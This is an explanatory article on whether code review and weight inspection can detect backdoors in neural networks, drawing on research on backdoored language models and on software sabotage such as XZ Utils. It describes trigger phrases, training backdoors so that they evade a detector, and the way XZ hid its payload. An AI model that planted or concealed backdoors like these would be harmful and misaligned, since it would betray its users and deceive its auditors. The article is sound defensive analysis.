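# Whether code review can detect backdoors and vulnerabilities in neural network models

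## What a reviewer looks for in code and in a trained network

Code review means reading a program's source code to find mistakes and security problems, and it is usually done by someone other than the author. It is possible because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. A neural network is a long calculation made of simple, repetitive steps, and its results depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the network handles a large collection of examples well. No one can read the weights the way they would read a program.

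Whether code review can detect backdoors and vulnerabilities in a model depends on where they are. Review can catch tampering in the code around a model, such as the scripts that train it or the program that loads it. Reading that code reveals little about behaviour stored in the weights, because the same code runs both clean and tampered weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats the two as separate threats. Malicious code inside a model's files is a familiar malware problem for which scanners exist. Behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights is harder to find because the model contains no malicious code.

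### Flaws and backdoors

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it is usually accidental. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone added on purpose and can set off later. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, break a software backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state in which the attacker ends up. In one of their real cases, a D-Link router, the input arrives over the network, and the trigger is a particular string in the field where a web browser normally identifies itself. The payload skips the password check, which gives the attacker the same access to the router's settings as its owner.

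The terms "trigger" and "payload" carry over to neural networks. The trigger is the input or condition that sets off a backdoor, and the payload is what the system does in response. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a language model that mostly names capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger and the agreement is the payload, and nothing in the model's ordinary answers reveals either.

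A backdoor differs from a flaw in being intentional, and code often reveals little about intention. For example, a buffer overflow is a common bug in which a program copies input into a space too small for it and overwrites the neighbouring memory. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. The bug is a backdoor only if the programmer wrote it deliberately, but the deliberate and accidental versions may be identical. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and accept that no technical test can distinguish it from an accident. Evidence of intention has to come from elsewhere, such as the log of who changed which line and whether the change had a legitimate reason.

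GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as a bug. Its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. The other 83% may not all be accidental, since a successful bugdoor would be counted among them.

Deliberate backdoors are harder to find than accidental flaws. Accidental flaws occur where programmers tend to make mistakes, and reviewers learn to check those places. Someone planting a backdoor chooses where to hide it and can test it against known checks before anyone else sees the code. Many automated tests detect crashes, but a backdoor is working functionality, and as Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROSA*, a well-coded one should not cause a crash. Finding a backdoor by hand requires reading large amounts of code, which is so slow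 that often nobody does it. All eleven real backdoors in Thomas and Francillon's table had an explicit trigger and none was deniable, but the table can include only backdoors that somebody found.

In Khilar's experiments, an attacker who knew the check could evade it. A fixed test that examined the weights without running the model ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained two backdoors with a penalty for being detectable by that test. The test found neither at any penalty strength, and both worked as reliably as before. Khilar tried this evasion on only two backdoors, and the models were small.

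### The parts of a model

"The model" is a loose name for several things, and a reviewer can inspect each of them separately.

| Part | What it is | Readable as code? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which training derives the weights | No. A person can read single items, but hardly the whole collection |
| Training code | The program that feeds in the examples and adjusts the weights | Yes |
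| Architecture definition | The program text that fixes the layers, their sizes and their order | Yes |
| Weights | The learned numbers | No |
| Model file and loader | The saved file that holds the weights (a checkpoint) and the program that opens it | The loader, yes. The file is mostly numbers, but some formats can also carry executable code |
| Compiler and runtime | The software that translates the network into instructions for a chip and carries them out | Yes, if the supplier publishes the source. Otherwise only as machine code |

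*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a Linux Foundation scheme for grading how completely developers release a model, divides a model into 17 components. In its summary of the scheme, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists four separate bodies of code, for preparing data, for training and testing, for running the model and for evaluating it. Some grades do not require every component, so a model can count as open to some degree even if a reviewer lacks some of them.

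The gaps matter because tampering in one part can leave its effect in another. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing the training code, and they note that code inspection can discover such changes. Someone who receives only the finished checkpoint can't inspect that code, because it ran on another person's computer and the checkpoint contains only the resulting weights.

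Microsoft warns that an attacker can place malware in a model file or its accompanying data so that opening the file runs the attacker's code on the host. This attack targets the computer, and the network's answers may still be sound. Ordinary malware scanning is the right first defence, but a clean scan does not show that the weights are safe.

### The same backdoor as text and as numbers

A toy login check shows what is lost when code is turned into weights. The function below takes `valid`, which is 1 if the user's password is correct and 0 otherwise, and three bits that the user can set freely. A result of 1 logs the user in.

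```
def login(valid, k1, k2, k3):
    if (k1, k2, k3) == (1, 0, 1):
        return 1
    return valid
```

The second line is the backdoor's trigger and the third is its payload. Anyone who sends the digits 1, 0, 1 gets in without a password. A reviewer can be suspicious without knowing the secret, because the text shows a comparison with a fixed value and a way around the password check. Kokkonis and colleagues use much the same construction, an extra "if" with a hard-coded password, to illustrate a backdoor in sudo, the Unix tool that runs commands with another user's privileges.

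A neural network layer can do this job without an "if". A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Here the matrix W has a single row, the input x is the column (valid, k1, k2, k3, 1), and any output above zero opens the door.

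```
y = ReLU(W x),    W = [ 3   1   -1   1   -1 ]
```

Written out, the layer computes 3·valid + k1 − k2 + k3 − 1 and replaces a negative total with zero.

| valid | k1, k2, k3 | Total | After ReLU | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | closed |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | closed |
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | open (trigger) |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | open |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | open |

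A layer without the backdoor would have the row [1 0 0 0 0]. The same line of code, a matrix product and a ReLU, runs both layers, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell them apart. With five labelled numbers, one can still work out by hand what the layer does. In a real network, most layers take their inputs from earlier layers, whose outputs have no labels, and there are far more rows. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) put a working backdoor into a language model by rewriting seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, without changing the code that runs the model. A neuron is roughly one row of the matrix together with the function applied to its result.

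Testing does not easily make up for this. The toy login has sixteen possible inputs, and the backdoored version differs from the clean one on exactly one of them. If the secret had 64 digits instead of three, the two versions would differ on one input in 2^65, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

Testers have more ways to find a backdoor in conventional software. Fuzzers, programs that bombard other programs with generated inputs, can break a comparison with a secret value into small steps and solve them one at a time. Kokkonis and colleagues extended fuzzing to detect the payload as well. Their tool compares the requests that a program makes to the operating system on similar inputs, on the reasoning that a backdoor must eventually make unusual ones. It found all 17 backdoors in their benchmark, seven authentic and ten synthetic, in an hour and a half on average. Neither method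 works on the toy layer, because every input goes through the same multiplications and the payload is just a different number at the end. Learned triggers, however, tend to be inexact. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger phrase was often enough to set off a backdoor in a language model, so a searcher often doesn't have to guess the whole phrase.

### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor with black-box access can only run the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's full description, including its weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications that it kept back, and the model may pass easily, but such spot checks miss behaviour on rare inputs.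 The company could have arranged for a tiny change in the last digits of the requested amount to guarantee approval, and could then sell that knowledge to applicants. White-box access gives the bank more to examine, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for certain kinds of network even this is not enough to detect a backdoor.

A clean reference is a trusted original that an auditor can compare with a suspect copy. It can be an earlier version of the source code, the layout of a chip, or a checkpoint from a known developer. Comparing source code produces a list of changed lines that a person can read. Comparing weights produces an exact table of differences, but the table is hard to interpret because legitimate further training (fine-tuning) also changes numbers throughout the network. Khilar measured this problem on two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of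 one model, ranking every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's changes acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score mostly reflected the original model and had nothing to do with a backdoor. The test worked only after Khilar calibrated it against several clean fine-tunes.

### How much a flag is worth

Two rates describe the performance of any check. The detection rate is the share of tampered items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Neither tells an auditor what she most wants to know, which is how likely a flagged item is to be tampered with. For that she also needs the base rate, the share of all items that are tampered with in the first place. With p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem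 gives:

```
P(tampered, given a flag) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
```

Suppose a check detects 90% of tampered items and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and one item in 1,000 is tampered with. The probability that a flagged item is tampered with is (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 0.9%. In a collection of 10,000 models, the check would flag nine of the ten tampered models along with 999 clean ones.

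These rates are close to what a real detector has achieved. Of the detectors Zeng and colleagues tested without a clean reference, the best flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could easily be half or double that. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were tampered with, a flag from this detector would again be right about 0.9% of the time. Nobody knows what share of models in circulation has been tampered with, so any such calculation has to assume a base rate.

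Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the same problem for systems that watch computer logs for break-ins and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. Applying his formula to the example above confirms this. Increasing the detection rate from 90% to 100% raises the chance that a flag is right only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 0.1% raises it to 47%. Axelsson's practical worry was that operators who see enough false alarms learn to ignore all alarms.

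False positives do less harm when each flag comes with a candidate trigger, because an auditor can settle the flag much faster. She enters the candidate and sees what the model does, which takes minutes in Khilar's example. If all she has is a verdict of "suspicious" on 1,008 models, she has to investigate each one.

The detection rate itself poses a more awkward problem, because researchers measure it on backdoors that they or their colleagues made. It applies to an attacker's backdoor only to the extent that his resembles theirs. If he has trained his model against the check, as Khilar did, the detection rate for that model may be close to zero, whatever the published figure. Once the detection rate falls as low as the false positive rate, a flag leaves the chance of tampering at the one in 1,000 that the auditor started from.

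## How often human reviewers find ordinary security flaws

Reviewers can read the code around a neural network, but they won't find every flaw in it. Researchers can measure how often people find flaws by giving many reviewers the same code, which contains known flaws, and counting how many reviewers find each one.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, hired 30 developers to review a small content management system, the kind of program that runs a blog or company website. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. In SQL injection, a program inserts a user's text into a database command, so the user can add commands of their own. In cross-site scripting, text that one visitor submits runs as a program in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious website sends requests to another site in the name of a user who is logged in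 there.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a Berkeley dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that reviewers were not very effective overall and that their performance varied widely. Neither experience nor education correlated with how well a reviewer did, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 30.

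Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion. An employer who picks the reviewer with the most findings will probably also get more false alarms.

### Knowing what to look for

Reviewers may miss a flaw because they don't recognize it or because they aren't thinking about security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations on 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told them only that the study was about code review.

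The code came in two versions, both of which failed to check user input. Eighty participants got a version open to SQL injection because it put an employee's ID straight into a database query. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. SQL injection is a textbook attack and the vulnerable query was visible in the code, whereas reviewers of the second version had to work out for themselves what someone could do with a negative number.

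In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing range check. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, and seven found the missing range check. Sixty people never found their flaw, including 45 who had the version with the missing range check. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that participants were paying attention.

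The warning helped, but the same people were reading the code a second time, which might have helped without any warning. A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem by assigning different instructions at random. Its 150 participants were given a 160-line change for registering users of a web service. The change had two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling function that attackers can break.

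One group received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to focus on security. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a seven-item checklist containing only points relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
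|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarize this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the eight is an odds ratio, where the odds are finds divided by misses. Across the two flaws, reviewers without instructions found a flaw 8 times and missed one 58 times, while the other groups found one 127 times and missed one 107 times. The odds therefore rose from 0.14 to 1.19, a factor of about 8.6. The probability of finding a given flaw rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for one request.

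The checklists produced no statistically significant improvement, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of ten percentage points or more. The participants' comments suggest why a checklist might not help much. One participant with a checklist had thought MD5 was a good choice, and an item asking about the algorithm's strength can't correct that belief unless the reviewer looks it up. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand each found both flaws.

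### How many reviewers it takes

Several reviewers will find more than one. If each reviewer has probability p of finding a flaw, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n reviewers finds it is:

```
P(at least one finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Three reviewers would have a 90% chance of catching the SQL injection in the 2021 experiment, but it would take ten to have the same chance of catching the missing range check. In the 2022 experiment, the same chance of catching the password in the log would take four reviewers who had been asked to focus on security, or about 75 who had not. The estimate of 75 is based on one person's success and could be far off, but asking reviewers to focus on security is clearly cheaper than hiring more of them. Braz and colleagues note that the Berkeley researchers also thought manual review could be too expensive to be practical, because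 finding a vulnerability takes several people.

The formula is probably too optimistic for a real team. Colleagues tend to share training and habits, so they are likely to miss the same things. They may also rely on each other to catch flaws. Three of the uninstructed participants in the 2022 experiment said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

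### Reviews in working projects

Volunteers reading unfamiliar code for half an hour may behave differently from developers who maintain a program for years. Public review comments from open-source projects show how those developers review code.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. They looked for comments about coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that can lead to a vulnerability. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of the 40 categories in a standard catalogue of weaknesses, but the weaknesses they discussed most did not closely match the projects' known vulnerabilities. Errors in handling memory and other resources were among the least discussed, at 4–9% of the concerns, but accounted for 17–29% of the known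 vulnerabilities.

OpenSSL's reviewers missed Heartbleed, a vulnerability that exposed data on many servers between 2012 and 2014. A client could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so if a client overstated it, the server also sent back other data from its memory, which could include secrets. The fix was to check the length. In the 2021 experiment, 52 of 66 participants overlooked a similar flaw, in which the program used a number from the user without checking it.

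Developers don't always fix the weaknesses that reviewers find. Charoenwet and colleagues found that developers tried to fix the problem in only 39–41% of the cases where a reviewer raised a security concern. In another 30–36%, they acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it in the change under review, because they either left it for a separate change or couldn't agree on a solution. Some of the remaining concerns turned out to be unfounded, but in 6–9% of cases the project accepted the code while the discussion was still unresolved.

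*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The share caught, 58%, is not a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately. They found the first by searching review comments for security-related words and the second by tracing known security bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered. The comparison is more informative about which kinds of flaw reviewers catch than about how often they catch them.

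| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on the timing of parallel tasks) | 73 | 10 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |

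Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much code a reviewer has to read. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function in a single line, but to see that a program uses memory after releasing it, they have to follow that memory through code that may be in several files. The search method probably exaggerates the contrast, because its search words included "race", "leak" and the names of several dangerous functions, which made catches of some kinds of flaw easy to find. The method is unlikely to account for a difference as large as that between 53 out of 53 and 9 out of 81.

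Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched many directories. They did better when they took longer over the review or had reviewed the same file before. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall did slightly worse, and Paul and colleagues suggest this may be due to fatigue or haste. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which is another reason to doubt that the calculation above applies to a real team. These are correlations, though, and a team may assign more reviewers to changes that are harder to check.

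Ordinary review can miss many flaws and still remove a good number of them. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

### Tools that read the code

Static analysis tools search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. They don't get tired and can examine every change, but their usefulness depends on how much of what they report is relevant.

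*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested these tools on real code changes, because artificial examples can make them look more effective than they are. The 815 changes had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. A single tool could produce a warning somewhere in the vulnerable functions for 52% of the changes. That figure overstates how well the tool detected vulnerabilities, because at least 76% of the warnings in those functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. For 22% of the changes, the tools had no rule covering the problem.

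Even an irrelevant warning can direct a reviewer to the right function. When the researchers put functions with warnings at the top of the reading list, a reviewer had to read 13% less harmless code before reaching the first vulnerable function. This saving is modest, and it comes with false alarms. A review of 89 earlier works, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), found that more than half mention false positives as a problem.

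Human reviewers and tools often examine one change at a time, but a vulnerability can build up over several changes that each look harmless. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects such cases in Python and runs two common tools on them, first on each contributing change separately and then on the complete program just before the fix. The difference between the two detection rates is the share of vulnerabilities that a tool can catch only when it scans the complete program.

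### How far the figures carry

The experiments were in some ways easier than ordinary code review. The code was short and included everything needed to find the flaw, and the flaws were of well-documented types. Braz and colleagues expect larger changes to be harder to review because a reviewer has to keep more in mind. They also note that developers may be more attentive when reviewing their own project, where mistakes have consequences. The Chromium OS reviewers were reviewing their own project, and they still missed most of the input validation flaws in the sample.

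The two Braz experiments also did not measure the false positive rate. Every participant received flawed code, and the researchers counted only whether they found the flaws. Asking for a security focus may also make reviewers report more problems in clean code, as the Berkeley results would suggest. In a project where nearly every change is clean, the time spent on these false reports could offset much of the benefit of the extra detections.

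These studies give a rough estimate of how often reviewers find flaws in the readable code around a neural network. A reviewer who knows the type of flaw and has been asked to look for it finds it perhaps half the time or more in a short piece of code, and much less often if the flaw depends on distant parts of the program. The studies give no estimate for the network's weights.

The flaws in all these studies were either accidental or made to imitate accidental ones. Someone planting a backdoor could use the results to hide it from reviewers, for example by disguising it as a missing input check and spreading the change over several directories.

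## The XZ Utils backdoor and other deliberate sabotage of source code

A saboteur can disguise a backdoor as an accidental flaw or put it in a file that reviewers don't read. Whoever attacked XZ Utils spent more than two years getting into a position to put one in such a file.

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and many other programs use its library, liblzma. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On March 29, 2024, the developer Andres Freund announced that the two latest releases contained a backdoor, which is listed as CVE-2024-3094 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

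### How a stranger became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and change logs to reconstruct how the attacker gained access to the project. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, in October 2021. It was harmless, and the patches that followed look harmless even in retrospect. In 2022, two other names appeared on the mailing list, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented both people. Collin replied that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the public repository directly, and Tan first published a release in March 2023.

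As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024), so their changes no longer had to pass the kind of review before acceptance that researchers have measured in other projects. People could still read the repository afterwards, and automated tests still ran on it, but Tan had some influence over the tests. In March 2023 Tan redirected the bug reports from Google's free fuzzing service to themselves, and in July they switched off, for the fuzzing tests only, a feature that the backdoor later relied on. The July change could have been innocent.

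### Where the backdoor was

On February 23, 2024, Tan added compressed test files to the repository. A compression project needs such files, including damaged ones, to check that its programs handle them properly. Two of the new files held most of the backdoor in scrambled form, and no code in the repository unpacked it.

The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the package of source files that Linux distributions download and build into a working program. The archive contained a build script with a line that was not in the repository. During the build, that line started a chain of commands that extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that the chain did nothing unless it was running in a Debian or RPM package build on a common type of PC processor.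 Freund suspected that this restriction was meant to frustrate investigators.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that looking at the repository didn't reveal anything amiss. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have turned up the script, but its presence alone would not have looked suspicious, because such archives routinely include build scripts that the repository lacks. A reviewer would have had to compare the script with its usual published version, which would have made the altered line stand out.

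The two test files were in plain view in the repository, but people cannot read such files, just as they cannot read a network's weights. According to a project note written long before Tan arrived, many of the test files had no better "source code" than the files themselves. In early March, a memory-checking tool called Valgrind began reporting errors that the backdoor had caused. Tan first made a decoy fix in the readable code, then replaced the two test files, saying that the originals came from random data and the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Reviewers could not have checked this claim by reading the new files, but they might have been able to check it by asking Tan for the program that generated them and running it.

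Reviewers had a better chance of catching the XZ backdoor than they would have with tampered weights, which need no revealing line of code. The hidden XZ code could do nothing until a readable script unpacked it, so at least one line of text gave the attack away to anyone who looked in the right file.

Tan also sabotaged readable source code. A change on February 28 introduced a small typo into a test program that the build used to check whether Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do, was available. The typo kept the test program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. Collin appears in the log as the committer. He may have overlooked the typo, although Tan could also have forged the entry.

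### Slow logins

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote computer. The SSH server doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified the server to communicate with systemd, the software that starts and supervises services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, so the attacker could send a hidden instruction at the start of a connection and run any command on the machine without logging in. A reviewer of the SSH server's own source code would have found nothing wrong.

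Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor while investigating odd behavior on a development version of Debian, not while reviewing code. SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. In his measurements, a rejected login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to liblzma, where the backdoor was searching through tables of function names. He first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found that the problem came from the XZ project itself.

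The backdoor was discovered nearly five weeks after the release of XZ Utils 5.6.0, when the distributions that had adopted that release had mostly done so only in test versions. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have gone unnoticed until it reached stable versions. A black-box tester who checked only that good passwords worked and bad ones failed would have found nothing wrong. The backdoor was noticed only because of the time it took to run, and a backdoor in a network's weights need not cause a similar delay.

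Other attackers have also avoided the code that reviewers read. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how intruders replaced the release packages of two file-transfer servers, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, in 2010 and 2011. Users downloaded the tampered versions for several days. In 2021, by contrast, intruders put a backdoor directly into PHP's public repository, and developers noticed it before it reached a release. The researchers think their automated check would probably have stopped these attacks, but they do not make this claim about XZ.

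### The "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux

The XZ case shows how an attacker got around review, but it provides little evidence of how well reviewers spot a planted flaw in code they examine. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota tried to find out in August 2020 by sending patches under false names to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without telling them about the experiment. Each patch was meant to fix a small, real bug while introducing a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers called such patches "hypocrite commits", a commit being a recorded change to the code.

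The patches changed fewer than five lines each. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) say they planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct fix as soon as a maintainer approved a patch. They presented the experiment as proof that the attack was practical. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable versions of the kernel and led the response to the affair, describes what happened to the patches in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025). His account gives their claim little support.

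| Patch | Did it contain a flaw? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. The researchers intended one but misunderstood the code | Maintainers accepted it, and later removed it because of the false name |
| 2 | Yes | The maintainer rejected it at once |
| 3 | Yes | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but got no answer |
| 4 | Yes | The maintainer saw that it was wrong, and the sender apologized |
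| 5 | It was meant as a genuine fix, sent from one of the false accounts by accident | Developers ignored it because the author's name was invalid |

None of the three flawed patches got into Linux. Kroah-Hartman credits the maintainers with catching them all, though he adds that they "got lucky". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the researchers' paper, also examined the patches and agrees that developers rejected all three, but says that their reasons were not necessarily related to the planted flaws (IEEE S&P, 2021). The accounts differ on the fourth patch, which was harmless. Kroah-Hartman and the conference both report that developers accepted it, whereas the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that none of the study's four patches got past review.

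Three patches are too few to estimate a detection rate. A review process that caught only 37% of such patches would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

The withdrawn paper *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* (Wu and Lu) also has figures on past use-after-free bugs, a larger but indirect sample. Between 2015 and 2020, maintainers caught 56.6% of the bugs in a baseline group before accepting the patch, and 19.4% of those that involved tasks running in parallel. Wu and Lu call these rates upper limits because undiscovered bugs can't be counted. That holds only if they found every bug that maintainers blocked, since any they missed would make the true rate higher.

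### The second review

In April 2021, the same university group sent more patches, which were of poor quality but this time submitted in good faith. Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and halted contributions from the whole university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organized a second review of 435 earlier commits. By Kroah-Hartman's count, 95 developers took part.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the reviewers found 349 of the 435 commits correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 were wrong but had already been fixed by later commits. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or were removed at their author's request. So at least 64 faulty commits, or 15%, had passed the first review. Kroah-Hartman's slides give a figure of about 20%, which matches this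 breakdown only if all 86 commits outside the "correct" group are counted.

These 64 flaws were honest mistakes, although Kroah-Hartman had announced in April that the university's commits were in bad faith. Cook (2021), writing as a member of the board in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, conceded that the wording should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones. The accidental flaws may be more useful for judging code review than the three planted patches. Nearly all the university's changes were to error-handling code in obscure drivers (the programs that operate particular devices), where few people look and tests seldom reach, which would also make this code attractive to a saboteur.

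The change log made the second review possible. Once the developers had a reason to distrust one source of patches, they could use the log to find all of that source's patches and read them again. Someone who distrusts one contributor to a model's training data can't isolate that contributor's effect on the weights in the same way.

### Why nobody is likely to repeat the experiment

Critics objected mainly that the study deceived people who had never agreed to take part. The researchers did not ask their university's ethics board beforehand because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. The board later agreed, but the IEEE S&P conference found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The conference also objected that nobody had debriefed the maintainers and that the patches could have put bugs into critical software. Its committee thought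 a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced equally good evidence with less risk. Wu and Lu apologized for wasting the maintainers' time and withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it.

Linux now allows active research on its developers only if they opt in. That rule is reasonable, but it will make it hard to get reliable figures on how often maintainers catch sabotage they aren't expecting. Developers who know they are in an experiment may look harder than usual, and asking reviewers to look for security problems makes a large difference to what they find.

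### The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel

An earlier attack on Linux, in November 2003, was real, and a comparison of files exposed it before anyone had to judge the code. The kernel's main repository ran on a system called BitKeeper, and a server held a copy for developers who preferred a different system, CVS. An intruder altered a file in the CVS copy. BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, discovered the change during a routine check of the copied files, because the altered file did not match the original. The change never reached the main repository.

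The intruder had added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for other programs to finish. They looked like a check that rejected an odd combination of options when the user was the administrator, whose user number is 0. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value:

```
uid == 0     is the user the administrator?
uid = 0      make the user the administrator
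```

The intruder had used the single equals sign. Any program that called the function with that combination of options would have gained complete control of the computer. The break-in showed that the change was deliberate, but C programmers also make this mistake by accident, so the code alone could have passed for a typing error, much like the deniable backdoors that Thomas and Francillon describe.

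After the alarm, developers who read the two lines soon understood what the code did. It is unknown whether a reviewer would have noticed the missing character in an ordinary patch. The check that raised the alarm did not require understanding the code, but it did need a clean reference and a copy that was supposed to be identical.

### Clean source, tampered program

Even a perfect review of the right source files can miss a backdoor. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that the computer runs, and somebody could have altered the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this kind of attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

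His argument starts from the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language that it translates. To build a new version of a C compiler, they feed its source to the existing one. Thompson's attack then takes three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognizes the source of the login program and adds a backdoor while translating it. The login source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
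2. The attacker adds a second trick. When the compiler recognizes its own source, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler that it is producing.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it, and restores the original source.

No source file now contains any trace of the attack. Write B for the tampered compiler, and B(x) for the program it produces from source x. Then:

```
B(clean login source)     =  login program with a backdoor
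B(clean compiler source)  =  B
```

The attack persists because of the second line. Even if an administrator reads all of the compiler's source and rebuilds it, she gets the tampered compiler again. She could examine its machine code instead, but the tools for doing so are also programs, and Thompson noted that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader, or even the lowest-level code in the hardware.

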